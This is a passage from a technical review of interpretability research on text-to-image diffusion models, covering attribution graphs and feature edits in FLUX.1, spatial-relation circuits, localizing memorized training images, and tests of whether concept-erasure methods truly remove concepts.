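The researchers put the contributions of features they have not yet traced into separate truncation-error terms. They then merge each feature's occurrences across positions. Within each stream, they keep the features that account for 80% of the influence, and then the connections that account for 98% of what remains. For an image-stream target, merging reduces the median graph from 10,356 nodes to 900, and pruning reduces it to 310. Merging can hide a feature that supports the target in one part of the picture and opposes it in another, because the two contributions cancel.

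A person still has to interpret the graphs. The researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each one and grouped features that respond to the same words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate this step for language models. The method groups features without considering their layer, position or connections to other features, which human readers rely on.

The pruned graphs explain text features much better than image features. Earlier features account for 84% of the sum for text-stream targets but only 46% for image-stream targets. For the image-stream targets, error terms make up another 30% and the input embeddings 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest.

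Mazur and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original model by taking 30 influential features from each of 86 graphs. They removed one feature at a time from the unfrozen model and measured the effect on the other 29. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Ameisen and colleagues had obtained 0.72 in a related test on a language model. The correlation is based on absolute values, so it measures how well the graphs identify the features that matter, but not whether they correctly predict if one feature strengthens or weakens another.

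### How the text stream loses influence

Most of the experiments multiply a feature's strength by a number α in the running model. Setting α to 0 would switch the feature off, but the researchers suppressed features with values from −10 to −80, which reverse a feature's contribution and make it 10 to 80 times larger. Such a large change shows what a feature's direction can do to the picture, but is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength. The effect also passes through three more double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, none of which the graphs model.

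The researchers first studied how circuits change during denoising. For each of 20 pairs of a prompt and an image-stream feature, they traced a graph at each of FLUX.1 schnell's four steps, numbered 0 to 3. The text stream's share of all attribution fell from 89.9% at step 0 to 28.6% at step 1 and 5.4% at step 3. Its high initial share is partly unavoidable, since the image stream contains only noise at step 0. Connections between the streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of the total.

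If these graphs are right, changing text features should work only early in the run. To test this, the researchers suppressed the text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppressing them at steps 0 and 1 removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 pictures, while doing so at steps 2 and 3 removed it from none. The result fits the prompt-switching experiments of Sammani and colleagues, in which FLUX.1 dev settled many attributes early.

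The table shows the text stream's share in two other models, at steps with matching noise levels.

| Model | Pure noise | About 75% noise | About 50% noise | About 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 89.9% | 28.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 77.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.5% | 69.0% | 56.2% | 36.1% |

FLUX.1 dev closely matches schnell, so the early loss of text influence doesn't depend on schnell's four-step distillation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text stream stays influential for much longer. Suppressing text features late in the run might therefore work better in that model, but the researchers did not repeat the cat test on it.

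### Finding features that a list would miss

A researcher who wants to remove a baseball bat from a picture would normally look for concept features, which are active on the words "baseball bat". The graph for this concept also contains context features, which respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Mazur and colleagues suppressed five features of each kind on 16 prompts with three seeds. Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of the pictures. Suppressing the context features did so in only 6.3%, but turned the bat into something like a plain wooden stick in 87.5%.

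The last figure comes from three annotators who did not know which features had been changed, and it depends heavily on who judges the pictures. Qwen3.6, a vision-language model given the same pictures and instructions, found this outcome in only 37.5% of them. It labelled many of the stick-like objects as clear bats, although the annotators no longer recognized them as bats. Qwen3.6 agreed with an individual annotator on 49% of the pictures, while the annotators agreed with each other on 79%. In Qwen3.6's labels, context features still produced more sticks than concept features, so the direction of the result holds but its size is uncertain. In most of the other experiments, Qwen3.6's figures were within seven percentage points of the annotators'.

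Graphs can also reveal negative connections. In the graph of an image feature for cats, the researchers found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and weakens cat features. They suspected that this suppressor keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested it on 12 scenes with three seeds:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat features × −60 | cat removed in 88.9% |
| dog | suppressor × −60 | cat appears in 0% |
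| dog | dog features × −60 | cat appears in 2.8% |
| dog | dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | cat appears in 36.1% |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but almost never produced a cat. The combined change produced a cat in 13 of 36. This suggests that the suppressor matters, but the combined change also suppressed the dog features less strongly, which could explain the difference. Testing the dog features alone at −20 would have distinguished between these explanations.

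In another experiment, tracing a connection backwards led to a more precise edit. A feature in block 12 responds to reflections in water and mirrors, and its graph showed a similar feature in block 11 as its main source. On 17 prompts with five seeds each, suppressing the later feature removed or weakened the reflection in 48 of 85 pictures, but the reflecting surface stayed intact in only 18 of them. Suppressing the earlier feature affected 44 reflections and left 38 surfaces intact. Two other block 11 features with very weak connections to the target changed none of the pictures when multiplied by the same number. Only one annotator judged these pictures, and for the earlier feature the vision-language model counted 16 removed reflections, compared with the annotator's 44.

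The researchers also traced a feature for watercolour style to five components, including features for pastel colours, light haze, and clouds or steam. In their examples, changing all five together made the style stronger or weaker while the subject stayed the same. They did not measure this effect on a larger set of prompts.

The researchers found these cases in an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. The results therefore show that graphs can lead to effective edits, but not how often a graph for an arbitrary feature would.

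### Correcting a colour

The red stop sign allows a more direct comparison between graphs and simpler ways of choosing features. In the graph of the red feature, text features for "white" suppress it, while features that associate stop signs with red strengthen it and often outweigh the "white" features. Similar associations produce a red ladybug when the prompt asks for a black one, or a red pomegranate when it asks for a blue one.

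Suppressing the red feature alone corrected a minority of these pictures. When Mazur and colleagues also suppressed three associated text features from the graph, they got the requested colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each of the three prompts. But this edit may have worked better simply because it changed four features instead of one.

They therefore compared sets of four features, each made up of the same red feature and three companions chosen by a different method. The first method took the text features most active on the prompt, and the second took those more active on it than on a neutral prompt. The third, co-activation, took features that tend to be active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. None of these three methods requires a graph. The test covered eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one annotator judged the results.

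| Companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the requested colour in 82.1% of pictures, against 76.7% for co-activation, but the difference is not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage is that its features destroyed fewer objects, though this is also less certain than 240 pictures per method might suggest, because results for the same prompt tend to be similar. Of the 33 objects the graph's features destroyed, 30 were in pictures for a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". When the vision-language model judged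 the pictures, the gap in destroyed objects was 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.9, and was not significant. The researchers also already knew that the graph's features worked on three of the eight prompts.

Results on other models are more favourable to the graph. Mazur and colleagues built new graphs for FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and repeated the test with the vision-language model as the only judge. The table includes only cases where the unmodified model drew the object red.

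| Model | Cases | Graph: requested colour | Graph: destroyed | Co-activation: requested colour | Co-activation: destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 111 | 79.3% | 13.5% | 72.1% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 83 | 81.9% | 7.2% | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 99 | 65.7% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 57.6% |

The graph performed better on both measures in all three models, with larger gaps in the two new ones. But in Stable Diffusion 3.5 the edit destroyed a third of the objects, which is too many for it to be a practical correction.

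### Failures on counting and negation

Graphs were less successful at correcting other errors. For prompts that asked for five objects, the unmodified model drew 5.31 on average. The researchers then amplified the text features for different numbers, using 16 prompts and five seeds:

| Amplified number | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| three | 4.33 |
| four | 5.49 |
| five | 6.44 |
| seven | 8.05 |

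A larger number always produced more objects, but amplifying "five" made the count less accurate. This may be because, in the graph, "three apples" mainly activates the feature for "three", whereas "five apples" activates a mixture of features for numbers from two to eight. The model seems to represent the order of the numbers better than their exact values.

Negation failed more completely. The prompt "a room without a cat" activates text features associated with emptiness, but the model usually draws a cat anyway. Amplifying the emptiness features raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to only 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

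Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but doesn't pass it on to the image. Another explanation is that the text stream never represents the absence of a cat in particular. A feature that responds to "empty", "abandoned" and "without" doesn't specify what is missing, so amplifying it gives the image stream little information about what to leave out.

### Two circuits for the same spatial task

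Object positions were easier to control. FLUX.1 schnell has text features for "left" and "right", and the graph of a red object includes whichever one the prompt assigns to it. When the prompt placed a red object on the left, suppressing "left" while amplifying "right" moved the object to the right half in 85% of pictures, compared with 39% when suppressing "left" alone at the same strength. However, the researchers found no clearly interpretable position features in the image stream, so the graph doesn't show how the model turns the word into a location in the picture.

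Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced this step in networks they trained themselves. Their 10,000 training images each show two shapes, one red and one blue, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". The largest network has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each and only 64 image tokens. They trained some networks on prompts encoded by T5, and others on prompts in which each token had a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. The random vectors contain no information about a word's meaning or its neighbours.

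Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy of both types as near-perfect, although their more detailed results show correct spatial relations in 84% of pictures with random vectors and 81% with T5. Without the code for word order, accuracy was 21%. Cross-attention treats the prompt as an unordered set, so a network without that code can't distinguish "square above circle" from "circle above square".

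With random vectors, two heads do most of the work. Head 8 in layer 2 reads the relation word. For an image position i, its attention score is approximately

```
score(i) = (W_Q · p_i)ᵀ · (W_K · r)
```

where p_i is the code for that position and r is the vector of the relation word. For "above", the score rises smoothly towards the top of the picture. Since it depends on the position rather than on what is already there, the head can work at the first step, when the latent is pure noise. It adds a vector to the high-scoring positions that marks them as the place for the first object. Head 3 in layer 4 detects this mark and attends from those positions to the object's shape word, such as "square".

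Removing the first head's attention to the relation word reduced spatial relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing the second head's attention to the shape word reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had little effect. To test the link between the two heads, the researchers gave the second head only position codes and the first head's output. The marked positions attended to "square", and this pattern disappeared without the first head's output.

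The T5 network uses a different circuit. Hiding the relation word from it had almost no effect, whereas hiding the second shape word lowered the accuracy of relations by 50%. T5 mixes information between words, so the vector for "circle" in "square above circle" already contains the relation. Wang and colleagues split this vector into parts:

```
v ≈ v_second shape + v_second colour + v_first shape + v_relation
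```

They then subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". In their examples, the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. The seventh head in layer 3 turns the relation part into a gradient across the picture, much as the head for relation words does in the other network.

The T5 circuit was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, while the network with random vectors stayed at about 85%. The extra word shifted T5's vector for the second shape in a direction that the network processed as a change of position. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on a single word for both the object and the relation.

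Their results with CLIP suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A network trained with CLIP's text encoder also reads the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet adding "the" did not reduce its accuracy. The narrow training data may also matter. The captions never used "the" before a shape, so the T5 network had no examples from which to learn to ignore it there. Ordinary captions would have provided many.

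### What training from scratch gains and loses

The main advantage of training small models is that researchers can change one thing at a time. Zarei and colleagues could not tell whether PixArt-α and SANA store concepts differently because of their depth or their text encoders, since the models differ in both. Wang and colleagues could attribute the difference between their models' circuits to the text encoder because they kept everything else the same. They also knew every training caption and could check shapes, colours and positions automatically.

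But the small networks may not resemble larger ones. With three shapes and two colours, a network can rely on shortcuts that would fail on ordinary scenes. FLUX.1 also has no separate cross-attention layers, and its text vectors change from block to block. When Wang and colleagues applied their methods to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained relative of PixArt-α, only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable accuracy. For the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation information was mostly in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This differs from the small T5 network, although PixArt-Sigma also uses T5. The researchers identified three heads that likely handle spatial relations, but this evidence is weaker than the ablations in their own networks.

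Controlled training can also test explanations of why large models fail. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained networks of about 90 million parameters on rendered scenes with one to ten spheres. They controlled the number and variety of training images but did not trace circuits. With 2,000 images, the networks generated the correct number of spheres nearly perfectly by memorizing the training images. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images and recovered with 100,000. Making small numbers more common than large ones had little effect, but placing the spheres on a regular grid made counting much easier.

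These networks received each number as a separate code, without a text encoder, but they still miscounted. In a related test with unfamiliar combinations of colour and number, they were typically off by one. So a clear representation of the number would not necessarily fix FLUX.1's counting errors, though the mixed number features that Mazur and colleagues found in its text stream may contribute to them. Difficulty keeping many similar objects separate in the image could be enough to cause such errors.

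To test their findings in a more realistic setting, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on sets of 1,500 images with captions about either numbers or positions. The training loss fell for both, but accuracy improved only for positions. Counting accuracy got worse, as it had in the small networks with limited data. This makes it more likely that the small networks' difficulty with counting is relevant to large models, although fine-tuning a trained model on a few images is very different from training it from scratch.

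## Locating memorized training images

Jeong and colleagues' small networks memorized their training set when it contained only 2,000 images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on a far larger set, but it has also memorized some images. For some captions in the training data, the model generates almost the same picture whatever the seed, a near-exact copy of the training image paired with that caption.

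In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a whole training image. In template memorization, it copies part of the image, such as a background or a product, and varies the rest. Repetition is one known cause of memorization. *TACO* (2026) explains that repeated images carry more weight during training, and that a very specific caption can tie an image more closely to the caption's wording.

To confirm that a generated image is a copy, researchers need the original. For Stable Diffusion 1.x, they can find it through LAION's public list of image links. With the weights, they can also look for the parts of the network that produce the copy. In 2023, Ryan Webster published 500 LAION captions that appeared to trigger copies in version 1.4, and most later studies use them. However, Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that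 some captions produce copies only with certain seeds, and that Webster labelled only 86 as exact matches. Most studies measure copying with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. It gives two images a similarity score, and researchers count a score above 0.5 or 0.7 as a copy.

### Attention that fails to settle on the beginning token

Stable Diffusion's text encoder puts a beginning token before the prompt, and an end token and padding after it, to fill 77 positions. Each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it, so the beginning token contains no information about the prompt. It still receives more than 80% of the cross-attention for ordinary prompts, much like the attention sinks described earlier, and its share grows during denoising.

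Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found that this doesn't happen with memorized prompts. Much of the attention stays on a few "trigger" tokens among the prompt words, the end token and the padding. The researchers measured the difference by entropy. If ā_i is the share of attention that token i receives at step t, averaged over layers, heads and image positions, then

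```
E_t = − Σ_i ā_i · log(ā_i)

ordinary:    0.9 on the beginning token, 0.1 on one word     E = 0.33
memorized:   0.2 on each of five tokens                      E = 1.61
```

The two cases are invented, but they show why memorized prompts have higher attention entropy. Memorized prompts concentrate attention on triggers, but ordinary prompts concentrate it even more, on a single token. At the first step, ordinary prompts have the higher entropy because the model collects information from many of their words. Ren and colleagues therefore used the last fifth of the steps to detect memorization.

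The signal detects memorization, but not very reliably. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, retested the signal with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. It detected 43% of memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11% in version 2.0. A method that measures how sharply the model's probability peaks around an image detected 83% and 50%.

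### The end token's bright map

Entropy can reveal that a picture is a copy, but not which part of it the model copied. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the copied region of a memorized picture stays bright in the end token's heat map at the last denoising step. The map is normally almost black at that step because the model is only cleaning up fine detail and hardly needs the text.

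The researchers generated 16 images for each of 300 memorized prompts and 300 non-memorized prompts. The end token's attention was close to zero for ordinary images, higher for partial copies and highest for full copies. The method takes one run and doesn't need the training image.

Later work found limits to this signal. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, confirmed that the end token receives high attention for verbatim copies in version 1.4, but found that other tokens often peaked even higher. For template copies in version 2.0, the end token typically received less attention than in ordinary pictures early in the run, and about the same later. This matters because a map of the copied region would be most useful for template copies. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) proposes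 looking instead for parts of the picture where the model allows unusually little variation compared with a baseline, such as the same model without a prompt. This method does not use attention.

Kim and No explain why the end token matters. CLIP's training optimizes only the end token's vector to summarize a caption, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions with more end tokens. All previously reported memorized prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, so the denoiser receives over 30 near-copies of the summary. The memorized pictures stayed largely the same when the researchers blanked out the vectors of the prompt words, but collapsed when they kept only those vectors and blanked out the end token and padding.

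Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses different padding, and exact copies of training images largely disappear from its outputs. Kim and No take this as evidence that padding contributes to the copying. But the version 2 models were also trained on data with fewer duplicates, so the padding may not be the main reason.

### Narrowing the search to single neurons

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeMo, a method that uses interventions to look for the neurons a memorized caption needs to reproduce its training image. A neuron here is one output of the value matrix W_V in a cross-attention layer. The search covers the seven cross-attention layers on the down-sampling path and in the middle block, because blocking value layers on the up-sampling path barely affected copying.

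NeMo first needs a quick test for memorization. It runs only the first denoising step from several seeds and subtracts the starting noise from the predicted noise. For memorized captions, the results look alike across seeds. The method compares them with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and then searches in two stages:

```
memorized:    highest SSIM between any two seeds > 0.428

candidates:   z = (activation − usual mean) / usual standard deviation
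              switch off every neuron with |z| > 5
              while still memorized: lower the limit by 0.25 and also add
              the most active neurons of each layer

refinement:   switch one layer's candidates back on; if the caption still
              passes as not memorized, drop them from the list
              repeat with single neurons
```

The threshold of 0.428 is one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 ordinary captions. Refinement reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim copies and from 674.5 to 21 for template copies. A single neuron was enough for 28 verbatim captions, while about a third of the template captions involved 50 or more. Some neurons were involved in many captions. Two in the first layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim cases.

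The table gives median results for verbatim captions. Lower similarity between seeds means more diverse pictures.

| Change | Similarity to training image | Similarity between seeds | CLIP score with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| NeMo's neurons off | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Four random tokens added to prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

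The control with randomly chosen neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters. Adding random tokens to the prompt reduced copying as much as pruning did, but anyone running the model can skip that step, whereas pruned neurons stay off in the published weights. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

The similarity scores miss some partial copies. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, separated each generated image into foreground and background before comparing it with the training images. Most of the removal methods they tested, including NeMo, eliminated over 90% of verbatim copies and most copied backgrounds, but copied foregrounds persisted. A single caption could also reproduce up to 17 different training images in 20 attempts, so a search that starts from one caption and one image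 can miss related copies.

### A few attention heads

Lian and colleagues looked for memorization in whole attention heads. They score each head by how much its attention tables with and without the prompt differ at the first step:

```
S = 1 − cos(A_prompt, A_empty)
```

For memorized images, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers had much higher scores than the rest. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers greatly reduced copying. Weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

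Switching off a head also removes useful information, so the final method removes only one direction from its output H:

```
R  = H_prompt − H_empty
H′ = H_prompt − λ · (H_prompt·R / ‖R‖²) · R
```

R is the change that the prompt causes. Setting λ = 1 removes the output's component along R and leaves the rest unchanged. This reduced copying as much as switching the heads off, with a slightly higher CLIP score (0.259 versus 0.248).

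The table compares the method with six others on all 500 captions, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lian and colleagues ran each method at four strengths, and the table shows results for the strength at which the generated images' similarity to the training images was closest to that of the head projection.

| Method | Similarity to training image | CLIP score | Seconds for 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
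| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | – |
| Head projection | 0.158 | 0.259 | 1,115 |
| Adjusting the prompt's vectors | 0.187 | 0.253 | 1,490 |
| Rescaling attention (Ren and colleagues) | 0.179 | 0.247 | 1,090 |
| Adjusting the starting noise | 0.169 | 0.246 | 2,385 |
| Moving the start to a less sharp region | 0.171 | 0.245 | 2,075 |
| Adding random tokens | 0.191 | 0.239 | 2,765 |
| Reversing guidance early on | 0.147 | 0.208 | 5,420 |

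The head projection offers the best compromise, but its lead is smaller when only verbatim copies are counted. At its strongest setting, it reached a similarity of 0.116 and a CLIP score of 0.257, compared with 0.112 and 0.252 for adjusting the starting noise. The average over 500 captions also includes many whose training images the model barely copies. Zhao and colleagues kept only captions with a similarity above 0.7, because weak cases make every method look better. On the template captions that remained in version 1.4, none of their methods lowered the average similarity from 0.776 to below 0.479, but they did not test head projection.

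Lian and colleagues measured only how many of NeMo's neurons belong to their selected heads, and did not test NeMo as a rival method. The overlap was 61% overall and 77% in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three heads chosen at random would contain 37.5% of a layer's neurons, well below the measured overlap.

Three in eight heads is more than "a few", and the early layers aren't the only ones involved. Applying the projection only to the other twelve layers lowered the similarity from 0.512 to 0.218, though it also damaged the match with the prompt much more.

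### Is the image gone after pruning?

Several members of the NeMo team later disputed the idea behind it. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) asked whether a pruned model could still produce the memorized image from an input other than the original caption. They searched text embeddings, the vectors the denoiser normally receives from the text encoder, including some that match no written prompt. They also tested Wanda, which prunes individual weights in MLP layers. The table shows the share of memorized images that the model still reproduced from at least one of ten seeds.

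| Model | Treatment | Original caption | Other embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| | Fine-tuning the whole model | – | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| | Wanda | 0% | 53% |
| | Fine-tuning the whole model | – | 6% |

The pruned models evidently still contained much of the information about the memorized images, because the same search reproduced almost none of the images that the model had not memorized. The length of the search matters because the embedding itself could supply an image. In version 1.4 it has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than the latent, and a search more than ten times as long could reproduce arbitrary images.

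Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorization isn't local. Embeddings that produced the same memorized image were widely scattered, and their activations differed about as much as those for different memorized images. NeMo and Wanda also selected different weights depending on which embedding they started from. NeMo still failed when more weights were pruned, and Wanda succeeded only at a pruning strength that badly damaged the model.

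This is strong evidence against pruning as a way to delete an image, but it doesn't refute the narrower result that a few neurons or heads matter for a particular caption. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that the neurons they identified only trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. Different embeddings may then reach the same stored content through different weights, which would explain why the selected weights vary. Lian and colleagues' results are also consistent with this explanation, because their ablations used the original captions and so identify heads that help a caption retrieve its image, not the place where the model stores it.

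Fine-tuning every weight would work even if only some of them mattered, so its success doesn't prove that an image is spread over the whole network. Fine-tuning with small LoRA matrices failed, which gives some further support to the idea that the image is distributed. Zhao and colleagues instead block memorized information during generation, accepting that it may remain in the weights, but anyone who downloads a published model can run it without the block.

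### Evidence beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x

Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorized captions in Stable Diffusion 2 or DeepFloyd. Later studies found some in Stable Diffusion 2.0, mostly template copies. Lian and colleagues used 219 of these captions, and their head projection lowered the average similarity from 0.631 to 0.266.

The evidence for Stable Diffusion 3 is much weaker. Only 32 of Webster's 500 captions passed Lian and colleagues' low threshold of 0.30, and those 32 had an average similarity of 0.337. The projection lowered the average to 0.222, but 0.337 was already well below what researchers normally count as a copy. Di and colleagues also saw little memorization in this model, but caution that the model may have memorized images with other captions.

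Verified pairs of captions and copied images are scarce for SDXL, so *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes creating them by fine-tuning the model on 51 of Webster's pairs. Looser copying is easier to find in other models. *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark of image generators, reports that six open models tended to reproduce the Getty Images watermark. According to Kim and No, nobody had yet systematically examined memorization in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

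## Testing whether a removed concept is gone

Pruning often left a memorized image recoverable, and a broader concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object or nudity, may also be recoverable after developers remove it. *TILDE* (George and Murata, 2026) lists privacy, copyright, trademarks and safety regulations as reasons to suppress such concepts after training.

Developers could instead retrain the model without the unwanted images, but this is expensive and doesn't always work. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). On 4,703 test prompts, the retrained model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. A filter on the finished pictures takes little compute, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch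 it off. Editing the trained model is meant to avoid both problems.

### Fine-tuning and closed-form edits

The same paper introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which fine-tunes a copy of the model away from a concept. The original model processes a partly denoised picture twice, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt. The copy then learns to return the following output when it receives the name:

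```
target = out_empty − η·(out_concept − out_empty)
```

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so the words "Van Gogh" push the picture away from his style. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs no image dataset, because the model generates the partly denoised pictures itself. One variant, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers and mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers, so it also works when the prompt doesn't mention the concept, but removing Van Gogh this way changed other artists' styles too. The researchers recommended ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity. They claimed that users could not get around the removal even with access to the weights.

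UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. Like LocoEdit, it solves a least-squares problem for the text matrices W_K and W_V, but it adds a list of concepts to protect:

```
minimize over W:   Σ ‖W·c − W₀·c*‖²   +   Σ ‖W·p − W₀·p‖²
                   concepts to erase      concepts to keep
```

Here c is the vector for an artist's name, c* is the vector for a substitute such as "art", and p is the vector for a protected concept. The edit takes less than a minute. The researchers erased up to 1,000 artists at once while protecting the rest of a list of 1,000. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1 after 100 erasures and to 21.1 after 500.

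### Blocking features with SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, suppressed sparse autoencoder features during generation without changing the model's weights. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and trained one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on a single block's activations from 50 denoising steps.

To find the features for a concept, they compare pictures that contain it with pictures that don't. The score has the same form as RIEBench's: a feature's share of the total activation in the first group minus its share in the second. SAeUron computes it separately at every denoising step and selects the features above a high percentile, on average only about two per object. During generation, it changes a selected feature's strength s whenever s exceeds the feature's usual average at that step:

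```
s′ = γ·m·s        γ < 0,  m = average strength in pictures with the concept
```

With γ = −1 and m = 3, for example, a strength of 2 becomes −6. This pushes the activation in the opposite direction, a stronger change than setting the feature to zero. The decoder then turns the altered features back into an activation for the next block.

UnlearnCanvas counts a removal as successful when a classifier no longer recognizes the concept in the model's images. It also checks whether the classifier still recognizes other concepts, so after a style is removed, it tests both the remaining styles and the objects. The table shows results for 50 styles and 20 objects. SalUn is a fine-tuning method that changes only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the removed concept.

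| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

SAeUron had the best balance for styles, while SalUn was better for objects. UCE reliably removed both styles and objects but damaged much of the content it should have preserved.

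### When a ruined picture counts as a success

A classifier can fail to recognize a horse because the edit removed the horse or because it turned the picture into a grey smear. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reran SAeUron on the benchmark's objects and used a vision-language model to check for such artifacts. This model found them in 57% of edited pictures and 2% of unedited ones. At a typical edit strength, 28% of the altered activation values fell outside the range the diffusion model normally produces.

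The features located the objects well, so Cassano and colleagues used them only as detectors and replaced the marked patches with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. Artifacts fell to 16%, the removal rate barely changed (from 87.2% to 85.4%), and the classifier recognized the style in 86.6% of pictures, up from 74.1%.

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) used SAeUron to remove nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes from other models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, its average removal rate was 97.4%, but its FID was 267, compared with 65 to 87 for the other methods, so the edit badly damaged the images. In one-step SDXL Turbo, the removal rate was only 43.7%. Baker had measured a much higher rate on the same model with SAeUron's feature selection, though for different concepts and with a different classifier.

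The same study shows why a removal rate needs a baseline. For Van Gogh prompts, the classifier counted his style as removed in 57.7% of pictures from the unedited one-step model, presumably because that model imitates him poorly or the classifier misses his style. ESD's 59.0% on this test is therefore almost no evidence that it removed the style.

### Avoidance and destruction

A model may still be able to draw a removed concept even if the concept's prompt now gives a clean picture without it. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a meaningless string of letters, and an edited model may treat "church" in much the same way. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes guidance-based avoidance, in which the prompt no longer leads to the concept but the model can still draw it, from destruction-based removal. In the second case,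 the model has become unlikely to produce the concept by any method.

Testing outputs with ordinary prompts can't distinguish these, so the researchers used four families of tests. The first searches for unusual inputs that still produce the concept. The second gives the model visual context, such as a picture with a missing region or one that the unedited model has begun. The third adds randomness during denoising so that the model can produce pictures it would otherwise miss. The fourth tracks what the model draws instead of the concept as the edit becomes stronger.

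Lu and colleagues applied the tests to seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. RECE repeats a closed-form edit to remove what the previous round missed, and STEREO searches for prompts that evade removal and trains against them. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model towards the concept and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the removed concept, and the last column shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts.

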